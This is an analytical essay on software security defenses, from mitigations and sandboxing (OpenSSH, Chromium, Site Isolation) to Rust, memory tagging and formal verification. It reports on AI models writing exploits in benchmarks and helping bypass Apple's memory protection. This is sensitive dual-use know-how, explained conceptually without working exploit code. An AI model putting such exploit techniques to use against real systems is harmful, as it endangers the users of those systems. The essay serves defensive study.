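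Their method represents an attack as a path through a graph. Each node is something the attacker knows or can do, such as "knows where the code is" or "can write to memory". Each edge is an action that leads from one capability to another. Some actions require two capabilities at once. For example, to redirect a stored address to the code they want, an attacker may have to know where both the address and the code are.

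A defense removes some of the edges or denies the attacker some of the knowledge. The researchers encoded 40 defenses this way, along with the protections each one relies on. A program then starts with the two things every attacker has, input to the target and the target's ordinary memory, and repeatedly adds the capabilities those make possible until there are no more to add. If the attacker can then reach a harmful goal, the design is fragile.

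The analysis reproduced several failures that had taken researchers years to notice. One version of SoftBound saved time by checking only writes, on the theory that reads cannot corrupt memory. The graph contains routes for all four known attacks on that version, because a bad read can load the wrong address just as a bad write can store one. Another group of defenses shuffled very small pieces of code so that attackers could not find useful fragments, but the graph shows that these defenses fail once an attacker can read memory. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the research community took more than a decade to establish that randomizing code could not stop code reuse by itself.

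These are reconstructions, however. The researchers built the graph from published attacks, including the ones it reproduces, so it was bound to do well on them. A graph built from the attacks known in 2000 would probably have lacked some of the necessary edges. The researchers accept that no such model can be complete, and they leave out failures caused by imprecise enforcement, such as overly long lists of allowed destinations.

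Their results on combinations of defenses are more informative, because nobody could easily have worked them out by hand. They found 55 minimal sets of memory-safety defenses that block every goal in the graph for a C program. When they assumed that part of the program was in Rust, a memory-safe language, only four of those sets still blocked every goal. The others catch a bad pointer only when the program tries to use it, and Rust code relies on the pointers it receives already being valid. Control-flow integrity has the same problem when combined with Rust, although each prevents hijacking when used alone.

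Moving a defense to different hardware can also break it. Graphics processors, which now do much of the world's AI computing, often lack non-executable memory and write-protected code. When Jacobs and colleagues removed those protections from the model, every defense that guarded code addresses became fragile, because an attacker could rewrite the code. The defenses that prevented memory errors were unaffected.

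### Were the mitigations worth having?

A mitigation that attackers can defeat may still make their work harder. In 1988 the Morris worm could take over a machine with one overflow. On a current Linux system with its defenses switched on, a single vulnerability often gives an attacker only one forbidden ability, such as reading kernel memory or writing to it, and neither is much use alone. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview gained full control of Linux, and it had to combine two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities each time. One of its browser exploits also used four.

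Longer exploit chains make ordinary bug fixing more valuable. Ross Anderson pointed out that an attacker needs only one of a program's many bugs. But an attacker who needs three particular kinds of bug at once can lose the whole attack when a developer fixes one of them, unless the attacker has another of the same kind. Mitigations account for only part of the added length, since sandboxes, which confine a compromised program, also force attackers to find more bugs.

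Mythos Preview's failures are better evidence. It found many Linux vulnerabilities that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans of the code, it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layers of defense, without saying which layers were responsible. The result would fit the older observation that a remote attacker has trouble getting leaked addresses back, although a later model may succeed.

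The first argument against mitigations is that they burden everyone who is not under attack. The security researcher halvarflake (2020), who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, calls this burden a tax and complains that designers often justify it only by saying that a feature "raises the bar". He proposes a test in which the designers first state exactly what the mitigation will achieve, such as making reliable exploitation of certain past bugs impossible. An experienced exploit developer then gets four to eight weeks of full-time work to defeat it. He expects most mitigations to fail, which he considers good news because users will then be spared a useless tax.

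Mitigations add code, which can contain bugs of its own. Jann Horn of Project Zero made this argument in *Mitigations are attack surface, too*, an article about Samsung's Galaxy A50 phone. Samsung had added a security feature to the kernel to track the identity of running programs. Horn (2020) found a memory corruption bug in this feature and used it to gain control of the kernel, though not reliably.

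Samsung had also protected the records of each program's privileges. Horn showed that an attacker who controlled the kernel could ignore those records and read the user's data directly. In Horn's view, the protection stopped only attack tools that nobody had adapted to Samsung phones, and Samsung would have done better to work on keeping attackers out of the kernel. Samsung's changes also made it harder to keep the phone up to date. Horn's attack relied partly on a second bug, which Linux's developers had fixed more than a year earlier but which was still on the phone.

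Horn's evidence concerns one manufacturer's additions to one phone, and it applies poorly to canaries or non-executable memory. A canary adds only a few instructions to a function, and the processor enforces non-executable memory. Samsung's features were complicated, ran with full privileges and lacked review by the main Linux developers. The more a mitigation resembles them, the more likely it is to add a vulnerability. If it restricts only an attacker who already controls the system, it has little benefit to offset that risk.

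### Friction and hard barriers against AI attackers

Szekeres and colleagues divide mitigations into probabilistic ones, which rely on a secret, and deterministic ones, which enforce a rule. An attack on a probabilistic mitigation always has some chance of success. A deterministic mitigation works like a small reference monitor and can reduce that chance to zero for whatever its rule covers. This distinction is close to the one between friction and hard barriers, but it does not settle every case.

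Non-executable memory is a hard barrier, but it does not prevent code reuse. Control-flow integrity is also a hard barrier, but the list of destinations it allows is often too long. ASLR is harder to classify. With 40 random bits, it is effectively a barrier against guessing, but it gives no protection once an attacker can read one address. In practice, ASLR requires the attacker to find one more vulnerability, and the protection it adds depends on how hard that is.

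In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues predicted that defenses that impose hard barriers would outlast those that rely on friction against AI attackers. They counted kernel ASLR as a hard barrier, although Mythos Preview had repeatedly bypassed it. In one case the model didn't need a memory error, because the kernel disclosed one of its addresses to ordinary programs by design. If models can find vulnerabilities easily, they can also easily defeat a defense that works by requiring attackers to find one more.

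The best-known figures behind the prediction come from tests on Firefox. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed them all in the next version. When researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In 29 further attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which is a major step toward a working exploit.

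According to a footnote, the test used a stand-in for part of the browser, without Firefox's sandbox or its other added layers of defense. The jump from 2 to 181 therefore shows a large gain in skill at writing exploits, but not how many of those exploits would have worked against someone's actual browser.

Later tests support the same conclusion and fill part of the gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks by academic researchers. One of them, ExploitGym, gives a model two hours to exploit a known vulnerability. Its tasks come from 898 fixed vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and many open-source projects. With selected mitigations switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if successes through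 other vulnerabilities are included.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. It leaves on an important defense, V8's internal sandbox, which is meant to keep a bug from affecting the rest of the process. The benchmark also repeats each successful attack with different memory layouts, so an exploit that depends on one fixed address will fail. Mythos Preview gained the ability to run any code in the V8 process for 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model did so for any of them under the same conditions, though one managed two when run with its developer's own software.

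One of the 41 cases illustrates how friction can disappear. The publicly known exploits for its vulnerability worked only some of the time, which deters attackers because they may get just one attempt before the target notices. Mythos Preview wrote a version that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had discussed the same approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. The obstacle was the amount of careful work involved, and a model can do that work even when it is tedious.

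The cost of an exploit is also falling. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits, which combined several vulnerabilities, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Professional testers estimated that they would have needed weeks to write other exploits that the model wrote in hours.

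When designers could not promise to make exploitation impossible, halvarflake wanted them to state how many months of work an exploit would take. In 2020 such an estimate could stay roughly valid for years, because expert labor did not suddenly become much faster. The suggestion is harder to use now, because an estimate could have gone out of date within months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A mitigation that works by slowing attackers down therefore needs retesting with each new generation of models.

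## Confining programs that may be compromised, 1999 to 2019

Containment is for cases where an attacker gets past a program's mitigations. Saltzer and Schroeder had such cases in mind in 1975 when they offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious, since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws.

Three of the principles matter here besides least privilege and complete mediation. Designers should keep a protection mechanism small enough to inspect line by line, because ordinary use rarely reveals its flaws. They should refuse access by default, because a person mistakenly left off a list of permissions will complain, while an intruder left off a list of prohibitions gets in unnoticed. They should also minimize what users share, since anything shared can carry information from one user to another.

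Unix, the family of operating systems that ran much of the early internet, made least privilege hard to follow. It distinguished mainly between ordinary users and the superuser, who controls the whole machine. A service that needed the superuser's powers for one task often kept them for everything else it did. In the late 1990s, two mail programs, Daniel Bernstein's qmail and Wietse Venema's Postfix, instead divided their work among several processes. A process is a running program whose memory the operating system protects from other processes.

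### OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Its server has to read data from users before authenticating them, and it used to do this as the superuser. It needed superuser privileges to use the machine's private key, check passwords and open sessions for other users, so an exploitable bug in the code that read network data could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

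Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split the OpenSSH server into two parts (*Preventing Privilege Escalation*, 2003). For each new connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child process. The child handles all the network traffic, including decompression and decryption. It runs under an account with no special rights and can access only an empty directory in the file system. Only the monitor has access to the private key and passwords.

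When the child cannot do something itself, it sends a request to the monitor. For example, the server proves its identity by signing a value with its private key. The child sends the value to the monitor and gets back the signature, but it never has access to the key.

The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. At first it accepts only two kinds of request. Once the two computers have agreed on encryption keys, it accepts only a request to check the user's name, and after that it accepts attempts to log in. If the child sends any other request, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login, a new child takes over with only the user's privileges. The operating system could not have enforced these rules by itself, because it does not track whether someone has logged in.

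The team changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added roughly 3,000. Counting the libraries it uses, OpenSSH then ran 17,589 lines without special privilege and 8,391 with it. If bugs were spread evenly, two-thirds would no longer give an attacker the superuser's powers.

That is a rough assumption, and the record of bugs is better evidence. Provos and colleagues list five that had let attackers become superuser. Three could be exploited before login: an overflow in a function that processed network packets, a flaw in the zlib compression library, and an error in one of the login methods. With the split, an attacker who exploited any of these would have controlled only an unprivileged process confined to an empty directory. The other two could be exploited after login, and would have given users no more access than they already had.

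No audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found the zlib flaw, because it was in someone else's library. The login flaw is even more informative, because privilege separation confined it even though its designers had not known about the flaw. Designers usually test a defense on bugs they already know about. Provos, in *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*, announced the project in March 2002, and the login flaw became public later that year. The official security advisory mentioned privilege separation as a solution.

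The split had almost no effect on speed because the two processes exchange very little data. Sending a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds, compared with 1.989 before. According to OpenSSH's documentation, privilege separation is now mandatory. However, a compromised child process can still open network connections or use up the machine's resources, and the design assumes that the operating system is secure.

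### Chromium's two halves

A browser is harder to confine than a login server, because it has to run programs that strangers wrote and show the results to the user. In 2008 Firefox and Safari each ran as a single process, usually with all the user's privileges. An attacker who exploited one serious bug could read the user's files or install software.

Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, describe a different design, which Google used for Chrome. (Chromium is the open-source project on which Chrome is based.) They assumed that the attacker already knew of an unpatched vulnerability and could get people to visit a malicious page. An earlier study had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. They wanted to keep such an attacker from installing malware, recording what the user typed in other programs, or stealing files.

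The design divides the browser into two parts. The rendering engine, or renderer, turns a web page into a picture by interpreting the page's code, running its JavaScript and decoding its images. These tasks are complicated and have a long history of vulnerabilities. The browser kernel stores cookies and passwords and handles the network, the screen and the disk. Chromium normally runs a separate renderer for each tab.

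Each renderer runs in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. On Windows, for example, Chromium gives the renderer credentials that fail almost every permission check. The renderer therefore has to ask the browser kernel for nearly everything, and the kernel limits what it can ask for:

- **Screen and keyboard.** The renderer sends a finished image, which the kernel copies into the page's part of the window. It receives keystrokes only while the user is typing in the page.
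- **Files.** When a user picks a file to upload, the kernel treats that choice as permission to read that file and no other. It saves downloads in one designated folder.
- **Network.** The kernel fetches web addresses for any renderer, but it refuses most requests for files on the user's own disk.

The kernel also avoids interpreting hostile data where it can. When a site supplies an icon for the browser's window, the kernel downloads the file and passes it to a renderer, which decodes it and returns plain pixels. An attacker who exploits a bug in the image decoder then controls a renderer and not the kernel.

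Before Chrome's release, the team found a flaw in the way the renderer handled XML, a common data format. A malicious page could use it to request material from elsewhere and read the reply. When the team tried this on the unfinished browser, the kernel blocked requests for local files but fetched pages from other websites as usual. The sandbox had protected the user's disk from a bug its designers did not know about, but not the user's information on other sites. Barth and colleagues had accepted this gap because pages routinely include images and other material from elsewhere, and a browser that blocked it all would not work with the existing web.

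To estimate how much the design would help, they examined the 129 vulnerabilities patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari over a year, and asked where each would have been in Chromium. Fifty-four of them let an attacker run any code. The sandbox would have contained 38 of those 54, about 70%, because they would have been in the rendering engine. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and the team could not classify the remaining five.

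This estimate is about bugs in other browsers, where attackers had no sandbox to get around. It also counts a bug as contained if the attacker could not reach the user's files, even if they could read the user's webmail. The result for the browser kernel may be more useful. Eight of its 11 bugs came from passing poorly checked requests to the operating system. More sandboxing would not have helped, because some part of the browser has to make those requests.

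The browser kernel was also large, with about 700,000 lines of code compared with a million in the rendering engine. That was too much code to test completely, and the Air Force's panel had required complete testing of a reference monitor in 1972. Chromium's developers later limited what else could go into the kernel by adopting *The Rule Of 2*, which allows a piece of code to have no more than two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy input, its language is not memory-safe, and it runs with high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and notes that it resembles his own warning about AI agents.

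A developer whose code has all three properties has to remove one by rewriting the code in a memory-safe language, moving it into a sandbox, or accepting input only from a source that the browser can verify cryptographically. The developer can also have a sandboxed process convert complicated input into something simple. For example, the PNG format is complicated enough that its decoder has had memory corruption bugs, but a grid of pixels leaves much less room for error.

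Chromium's developers acknowledge that the networking process on Windows breaks the rule, because it reads untrustworthy data, uses C++ and does not run in a sandbox by default. Chromium's security team also admits that the rule has prevented developers from shipping features.

### Separating websites from each other

The 2008 design did not stop an attacker who took over a renderer from acting as any website and reading the user's cookies for every site and the passwords saved in the browser. Web pages often embed other pages, such as advertisements, and Chromium loaded these in the same renderer as the page around them. A malicious page could therefore embed a page from the user's bank, and only checks inside the renderer kept the two apart.

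*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google closed most of this gap by giving each website its own renderer processes. The browser's privileged process blocks a renderer from accessing another site's cookies, passwords or stored data. It also filters out many files from other sites that are likely to contain private information.

They had planned this as a defense against bugs in the renderer, but Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, made it urgent. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces remain, and Spectre attacks use them to infer data that a program isn't allowed to read. JavaScript on a web page could infer other data in the same process this way, even if the browser had no bugs.

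Before Site Isolation, browser companies made the clocks available to web pages less precise, because the attacks usually depended on timing, but attackers could build other clocks or magnify the timing differences. The companies also changed how browsers translate JavaScript, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and still left some variants of the attack possible. Site Isolation is designed on the assumption that a page can read everything in its own process, so it keeps other sites' data out of that process. Once it was in place, Chrome undid both earlier changes.

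Google measured the performance overhead on users' computers in October 2018. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2. Because each process did less work, total memory use rose by only 9 to 13% (from 610 to 685 megabytes at the median). Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content, although going back to an earlier page slowed down more. However, the implementation took almost 450,000 lines of code, and much of the work went into keeping embedded pages functioning when the page around them was in another process.

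According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome turned on Site Isolation for all sites on desktop computers in version 67. On Android, it covered only sites that users log into, starting with version 77. Mozilla began a similar project for Firefox in April 2018 and was rolling it out in 2021. A Mozilla engineer quoted in The Hacker News (2021) had concluded that only separate processes could provide the protection that Spectre made necessary.

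Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported in Chrome between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's pages, and they concluded that Site Isolation would have countered such bugs by design. New reports of this kind fell from nine in the six months before Site Isolation launched to two in the six months after. The drop is only modest support for that conclusion, because the numbers are small and researchers may have lost interest in bugs that had become less valuable.

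### How attackers responded

A sandbox gives attackers a reason to look for a second bug. In March 2012, Google's Pwnium contest offered prizes for breaking into Chrome. Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) reports that one winner, known as Pinkie Pie, had to chain six bugs to escape the sandbox. The other winner, Sergey Glazunov, used at least 14, according to the Pwnie Awards' *Pinkie Pie’s Pwnium Exploit*.

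Seven months later, Pinkie Pie needed only two bugs. One was in the renderer's handling of a graphics format, and the other was in the layer that carries messages between processes (Chromium Blog, *Pwnium 2*, 2012). The attack earned $60,000. That layer is an attractive target because a compromised renderer can send it any message the attacker likes, and the code at the other end has more privileges. One bug in the right place can replace several others, so the number of bugs in a chain is a poor measure of a sandbox's strength.

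Attackers can also bypass the browser's privileged process by attacking the operating system underneath. Windows enforces Chrome's sandbox, so a bug in the core of Windows can let an attacker escape it. In February 2019, Google discovered that attackers were combining a previously unknown bug in Chrome with another in a Windows driver, which could give them more privileges and let them escape the sandbox (Google, 2019). Google updated Chrome within days, but Microsoft had to fix the Windows bug. Google thought the Windows bug was probably exploitable only on Windows 7, an older version.

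Some attacks on Site Isolation used bugs that made the browser put two sites in the same process, and others got around the browser's checks on which data a process could have. PortSwigger reported in 2019 that Google had fixed bypasses in several features, including one that handles payments. Another 14 bugs exposed images and media from other sites, which the design had never protected.

Chrome's security team still thought the sandbox and Site Isolation had made attacks harder. In a 2022 post that 9to5Google quotes, the team wrote that a single bug was almost never enough to do serious harm and that attackers often needed at least two. The team gave this as one reason the number of Chrome bugs used in real attacks had gone up. If each attack takes two bugs instead of one, the same number of attacks uses more bugs. The number of bugs used therefore doesn't show whether confinement reduced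 the number of people harmed.

### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein thought much of this work was a distraction. He had written qmail because he was tired of security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail program. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007), he reports that nobody had claimed the money, although more than a million mail servers ran the program. He knew of four bugs in it, none of which was a security hole.

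The documentation for qmail had presented its division into several processes with different privileges as a security feature, but Bernstein now thought that this division had not helped at all. An attacker who took over the part that sends mail could have stolen or altered all of the system's outgoing messages, however few other privileges that part had. Users had been protected because qmail had very few bugs.

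He gives a similar example from Netscape, an early browser. Researchers had confined the small program that looked up internet addresses so that it could not read the disk. A bug in that program still let an attacker change the addresses it returned, and so take over the user's web connections. Such bugs could do serious harm with or without the confinement, so programmers still had to fix them.

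Bernstein instead recommends fewer bugs per line, fewer lines of code, and less trusted code. He calls code untrusted if it cannot violate the user's security requirements no matter how badly it behaves. For example, a program that decodes a photograph can run in a sandbox where it can only read one file and output one image. An attacker who takes over the program can choose what the image looks like, but could already do that by supplying the photograph. Bernstein therefore objects only to sandboxes that leave something worth stealing inside.

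Colyer (2018), in a commentary with the same title, accepts the overall argument but doubts the claim that least privilege brings a system no closer to being secure. The history of browsers supports Colyer on both points.

Bernstein anticipated the weakness of the early Chromium design. In 2007, the year before Chrome appeared, he warned that operating systems did nothing to stop one web page in a browser from stealing data from another. Chrome's first sandbox protected the user's files, but many people kept their email and bank accounts on the web, where a compromised renderer could reach them. Site Isolation did what he had recommended by making the code that displays one site largely unable to harm the user's dealings with another. His sandbox for photographs relied on processors not leaking secrets between processes, an assumption he called debatable more than ten years before Spectre.

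OpenSSH already came close to his standard. It gives each connection its own child process, so an attacker who takes over a child before logging in controls only their own connection. Provos and colleagues wanted a successful attack to harm only the attacker.

But Bernstein's alternative has not worked for browsers. His program had about 125,000 words of code, and he had released no new version since 1998. Reis (2019), in the lecture *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, put Chrome at more than 5 million lines of C++. On one slide he raises the question "Just fix all the security bugs?" and then recommends approaching the problem from many directions. Nobody has kept a program of that size and kind nearly free of bugs. Chrome's first sandbox left the holes in place, as Bernstein said it would, but it forced attackers to find additional bugs before they could install malware. This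 benefited users during the ten years before Site Isolation was ready.

His emphasis on trusted code still matters for the parts that no sandbox can cover. Barth and colleagues thought further sandboxing would not fix eight of the browser kernel bugs, all of which were in code that had to be trusted. Chrome's developers now seem to agree that this code needs separate attention, and Chromium's security team has begun using Rust in the privileged process.

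### When confinement worked

Confinement worked best when designers knew in advance what a program needed. OpenSSH's developers could list every privileged operation in a login and the order of those operations. Chromium's developers could not do this for plug-ins such as Adobe Flash, which might legitimately use the camera or write to the disk, so in 2008 Chromium ran plug-ins outside the sandbox with all of the user's privileges. Chromium had an option to confine plug-ins, but it could break them. Several research browsers had stricter designs but failed on many ordinary websites, and one could not run Gmail.

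The channel out of the sandbox also had to be narrow. A request for a signature is easy to check and does not reveal the key, and a grid of pixels is safer to accept than a PNG file. But a confined program that does more for its user needs more kinds of request, and each kind adds privileged code that an attacker can try to exploit. Browsers have gained many features since 2008, which has made their channels harder to check.

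Finally, the sandbox had to contain little worth stealing, whether data or privileges. The first Chrome sandbox met this condition for files but not for web accounts, and fixing that took a decade. Chrome's network service still doesn't meet it, because one process handles traffic for every site. Chromium's developers would like to give each site its own network process, which would greatly reduce the harm from a compromise, but they worry about the number of extra processes the browser would have to run.

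## Removing whole classes of bugs, 2015 to 2026

Mitigations and sandboxes leave a program's bugs in place. The alternative is to write the program so that a whole class of bug cannot occur. Memory corruption was the obvious class to start with. In 2019 Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year involved memory safety. That share had barely changed in over a decade, even though Microsoft had been reviewing code and adding mitigations throughout. Google (2024) treats 70% as the norm for the industry.

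The steady share shows how much there was to gain from eliminating this kind of bug. It doesn't show that the earlier work failed, because Microsoft could have been reducing every kind of bug at the same rate.

### What the compiler rejects

Languages such as Java have prevented most memory corruption since the 1990s, but they usually rely on a background process to find memory the program no longer needs. That process slows programs and makes their speed less predictable, which is a problem for operating systems and browsers. Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, avoids it by checking most memory use before the program runs.

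In a use-after-free bug, a program gives back a block of memory but keeps the address and later writes to that address. By then the block may hold something else, such as another user's permissions. C compilers generally accept this mistake, and attackers have often exploited it.

In Rust every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, but each borrow must end before then. While one part of the program can change a value, no other part can use it. The compiler refuses to build a program if it cannot confirm that these rules hold, so it rejects some programs that would have worked, and programmers have to restructure them.

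A compiler often cannot catch a write to slot 101 of a 100-slot buffer, because the slot number may depend on the program's input. Rust therefore checks the slot number as the program runs and halts the program if the slot doesn't exist. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but cannot change the neighboring value. A commenter on Hacker News points out that Wuffs, a more specialized language from Google, checks these limits before the program runs.

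The compiler cannot check some necessary operations, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. Rust permits them inside blocks that the programmer marks "unsafe". Most of Rust's checks still apply there, but the programmer is responsible for the rest, and a mistake can corrupt memory as it would in C. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Rust's guarantee therefore has its own trusted computing base, which includes the unsafe blocks, the compiler and any C code in the same program.

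### Android's new code

Around 2019 Google began to favor memory-safe languages for new Android code. It left most of the existing C and C++ alone, apart from bug fixes. By 2022, Rust made up about 21% of new code written in C, C++ or Rust, and Google (2022) knew of no memory safety vulnerabilities in Android's 1.5 million lines of Rust.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Android had 223 memory safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Google estimated 36 for 2024, projecting from the 27 in the bulletins up to September. Memory safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over the same period, and dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

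If the counts and percentages cover the same bugs, Android's total fell by about half, from roughly 290 to 150. Vulnerabilities of other kinds did not fall, and may have risen from about 70 to more than 100. One would expect this pattern from a defense against a single bug class. Researchers kept finding the other kinds, so a general loss of interest in Android bugs is unlikely to explain the decline.

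Vander Stoep also reports that Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, in which Google had found one potential memory safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust rate is based on only one bug, and people have had longer to search the older code. But even if Google had missed four more such bugs, the density in Rust would still be a thousand times lower than in C and C++.

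The same figures show that Android's unsafe Rust has far fewer vulnerabilities than C, despite the common worry about unsafe blocks. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is unsafe. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they should contain around 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the real number is so much lower, but suggests that developers review unsafe blocks more carefully and keep them small enough to reason about.

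The one known bug was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. Google caught it before any public release. The new approach had not prevented the bug, but an older mitigation made it unexploitable on most devices. Android's memory allocator places forbidden regions next to large blocks of memory, and an overflow into one of them crashes the program.

Mitigations usually reduce speed or convenience, and Google expected Rust to do the same. But Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and developers had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers but did not assign the languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work teams chose to do in Rust.

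### Why the old code could stay

Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen by more than 80% by 2024, even though most of its code was still memory-unsafe. Google attributes this to most vulnerabilities being in new or recently changed code. Developers find and fix the older ones over time, so a company that stops adding new ones will reduce the total without rewriting old code.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for this. It used 5,914 vulnerabilities to estimate how long they had survived in 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium. Most had no record of when the bug entered the code, so the team estimated this from when developers had last edited the lines that each fix changed. The estimate for a single bug is often wrong by more than two years, but the errors mostly cancel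 out in large samples. On 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, the method overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or a little over four years. It ranged from about two years in Chromium to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, like radioactive decay. If λ is the average lifetime, the share of vulnerabilities still in the code after time *t* is

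*e*<sup>−*t*/λ</sup>.

About half of the vulnerabilities in a piece of code are gone after 1,041 days, and about 30% remain after five years, so new code has 3.4 times as many vulnerabilities as five-year-old code. With the average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years that Google observed in its own projects, new code has 7.4 times as many.

If developers add *r* vulnerabilities a year, the number in the code settles at about *r*λ, where additions and fixes balance. With 100 new vulnerabilities a year and an average lifetime of four years, the code holds about 400. If safer languages cut *r* to 10, the number falls toward 40, with more than half of the decline in the first four years. Google simulated a codebase that doubled in size every six years and took ten years to change languages. In the simulation, vulnerabilities fell sharply in the final year even though the amount of unsafe code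 was still growing.

A weakness of this reasoning is that a vulnerability only has a measurable lifetime if someone finds it. Old code may look safe partly because people search it less. The average lifetime of fixed vulnerabilities also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them than that they were finally clearing out the old ones. Clearing out the old ones should have changed the shape of the lifetime distribution, which stayed the same.

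Their pessimism about software in general strengthens Google's case, because if fixing bugs only keeps pace with new ones, the most useful thing a company can do is add fewer new ones. But the old code will need protection for a long time, since about 9% of its vulnerabilities remain after ten years, according to the curve.

### Checking memory in hardware

Apple has tried to protect existing code without changing its language. Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it introduced in September 2025 with its A19 chips and later included in the M5, builds on a technique from the chip designer ARM. The system gives each block of memory a small tag and puts a matching tag in the address that a program uses for the block. The processor compares the two at each access and stops the program if they differ. The tags differ when an access overflows into the next block, or when a program uses an old address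 for memory that the system has since retagged.

ARM's tags have only 16 possible values, so a wrong address will sometimes match by chance, and an attacker who learns the tags can match them more often. Memory tagging is therefore a mitigation that relies partly on a rule and partly on keeping the tags secret, but it applies to a whole class of bugs and doesn't require anyone to rewrite a program. Apple designed its version to stop memory corruption exploits. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) links these exploits to many of the most sophisticated attacks on Apple's devices. According to Random Chaos' *Researchers bypass Apple's MIE with first public M5 kernel exploit*, Apple has claimed that the feature disrupts every known public exploit chain.

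The first public success against it on the M5 came in May 2026. Calif, a security research team with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found the bugs on April 25 and had a working exploit about five days later, both with the model's help. The attack combined two vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user full control of a Mac with the protection switched on. Like the attacks that control-flow integrity misses, it changed only ordinary data. Calif took a 55-page report to Apple, according to CyberInsider, and TechRadar quotes the team calling the work a "glimpse of what's coming" for defenses designed before such models existed.

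The attacker needed an account on the machine, and attacking from there is much easier than attacking a stranger's phone over the internet. One successful exploit also doesn't show how many others the tags prevented. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026) quotes the security firm ironPeak, which still considers the feature "a real improvement". But the feature went only eight months without a public defeat, which is a short time for a flagship hardware defense.

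### Proving that bugs are absent

The reviewers of the 1970s and 1980s wanted mathematical proof that a system was secure, but hardly anyone had the resources to produce it. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its developers needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

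Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would change this. Their tendency to state nonsense confidently matters little here, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. People therefore don't need to trust the model or read its proofs.

Ten months later, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, tested this at scale by using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Google (2024) credits the service with finding over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects. But fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and people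 have found vulnerabilities in software that had been fuzzed for years.

Each library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more small test programs that pass input to it. Claude's task was to replace testing on many inputs with a proof about all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 of these programs, any input smaller than 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory safety error or a failed internal check. The proofs concern the compiled instructions, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the proofs.

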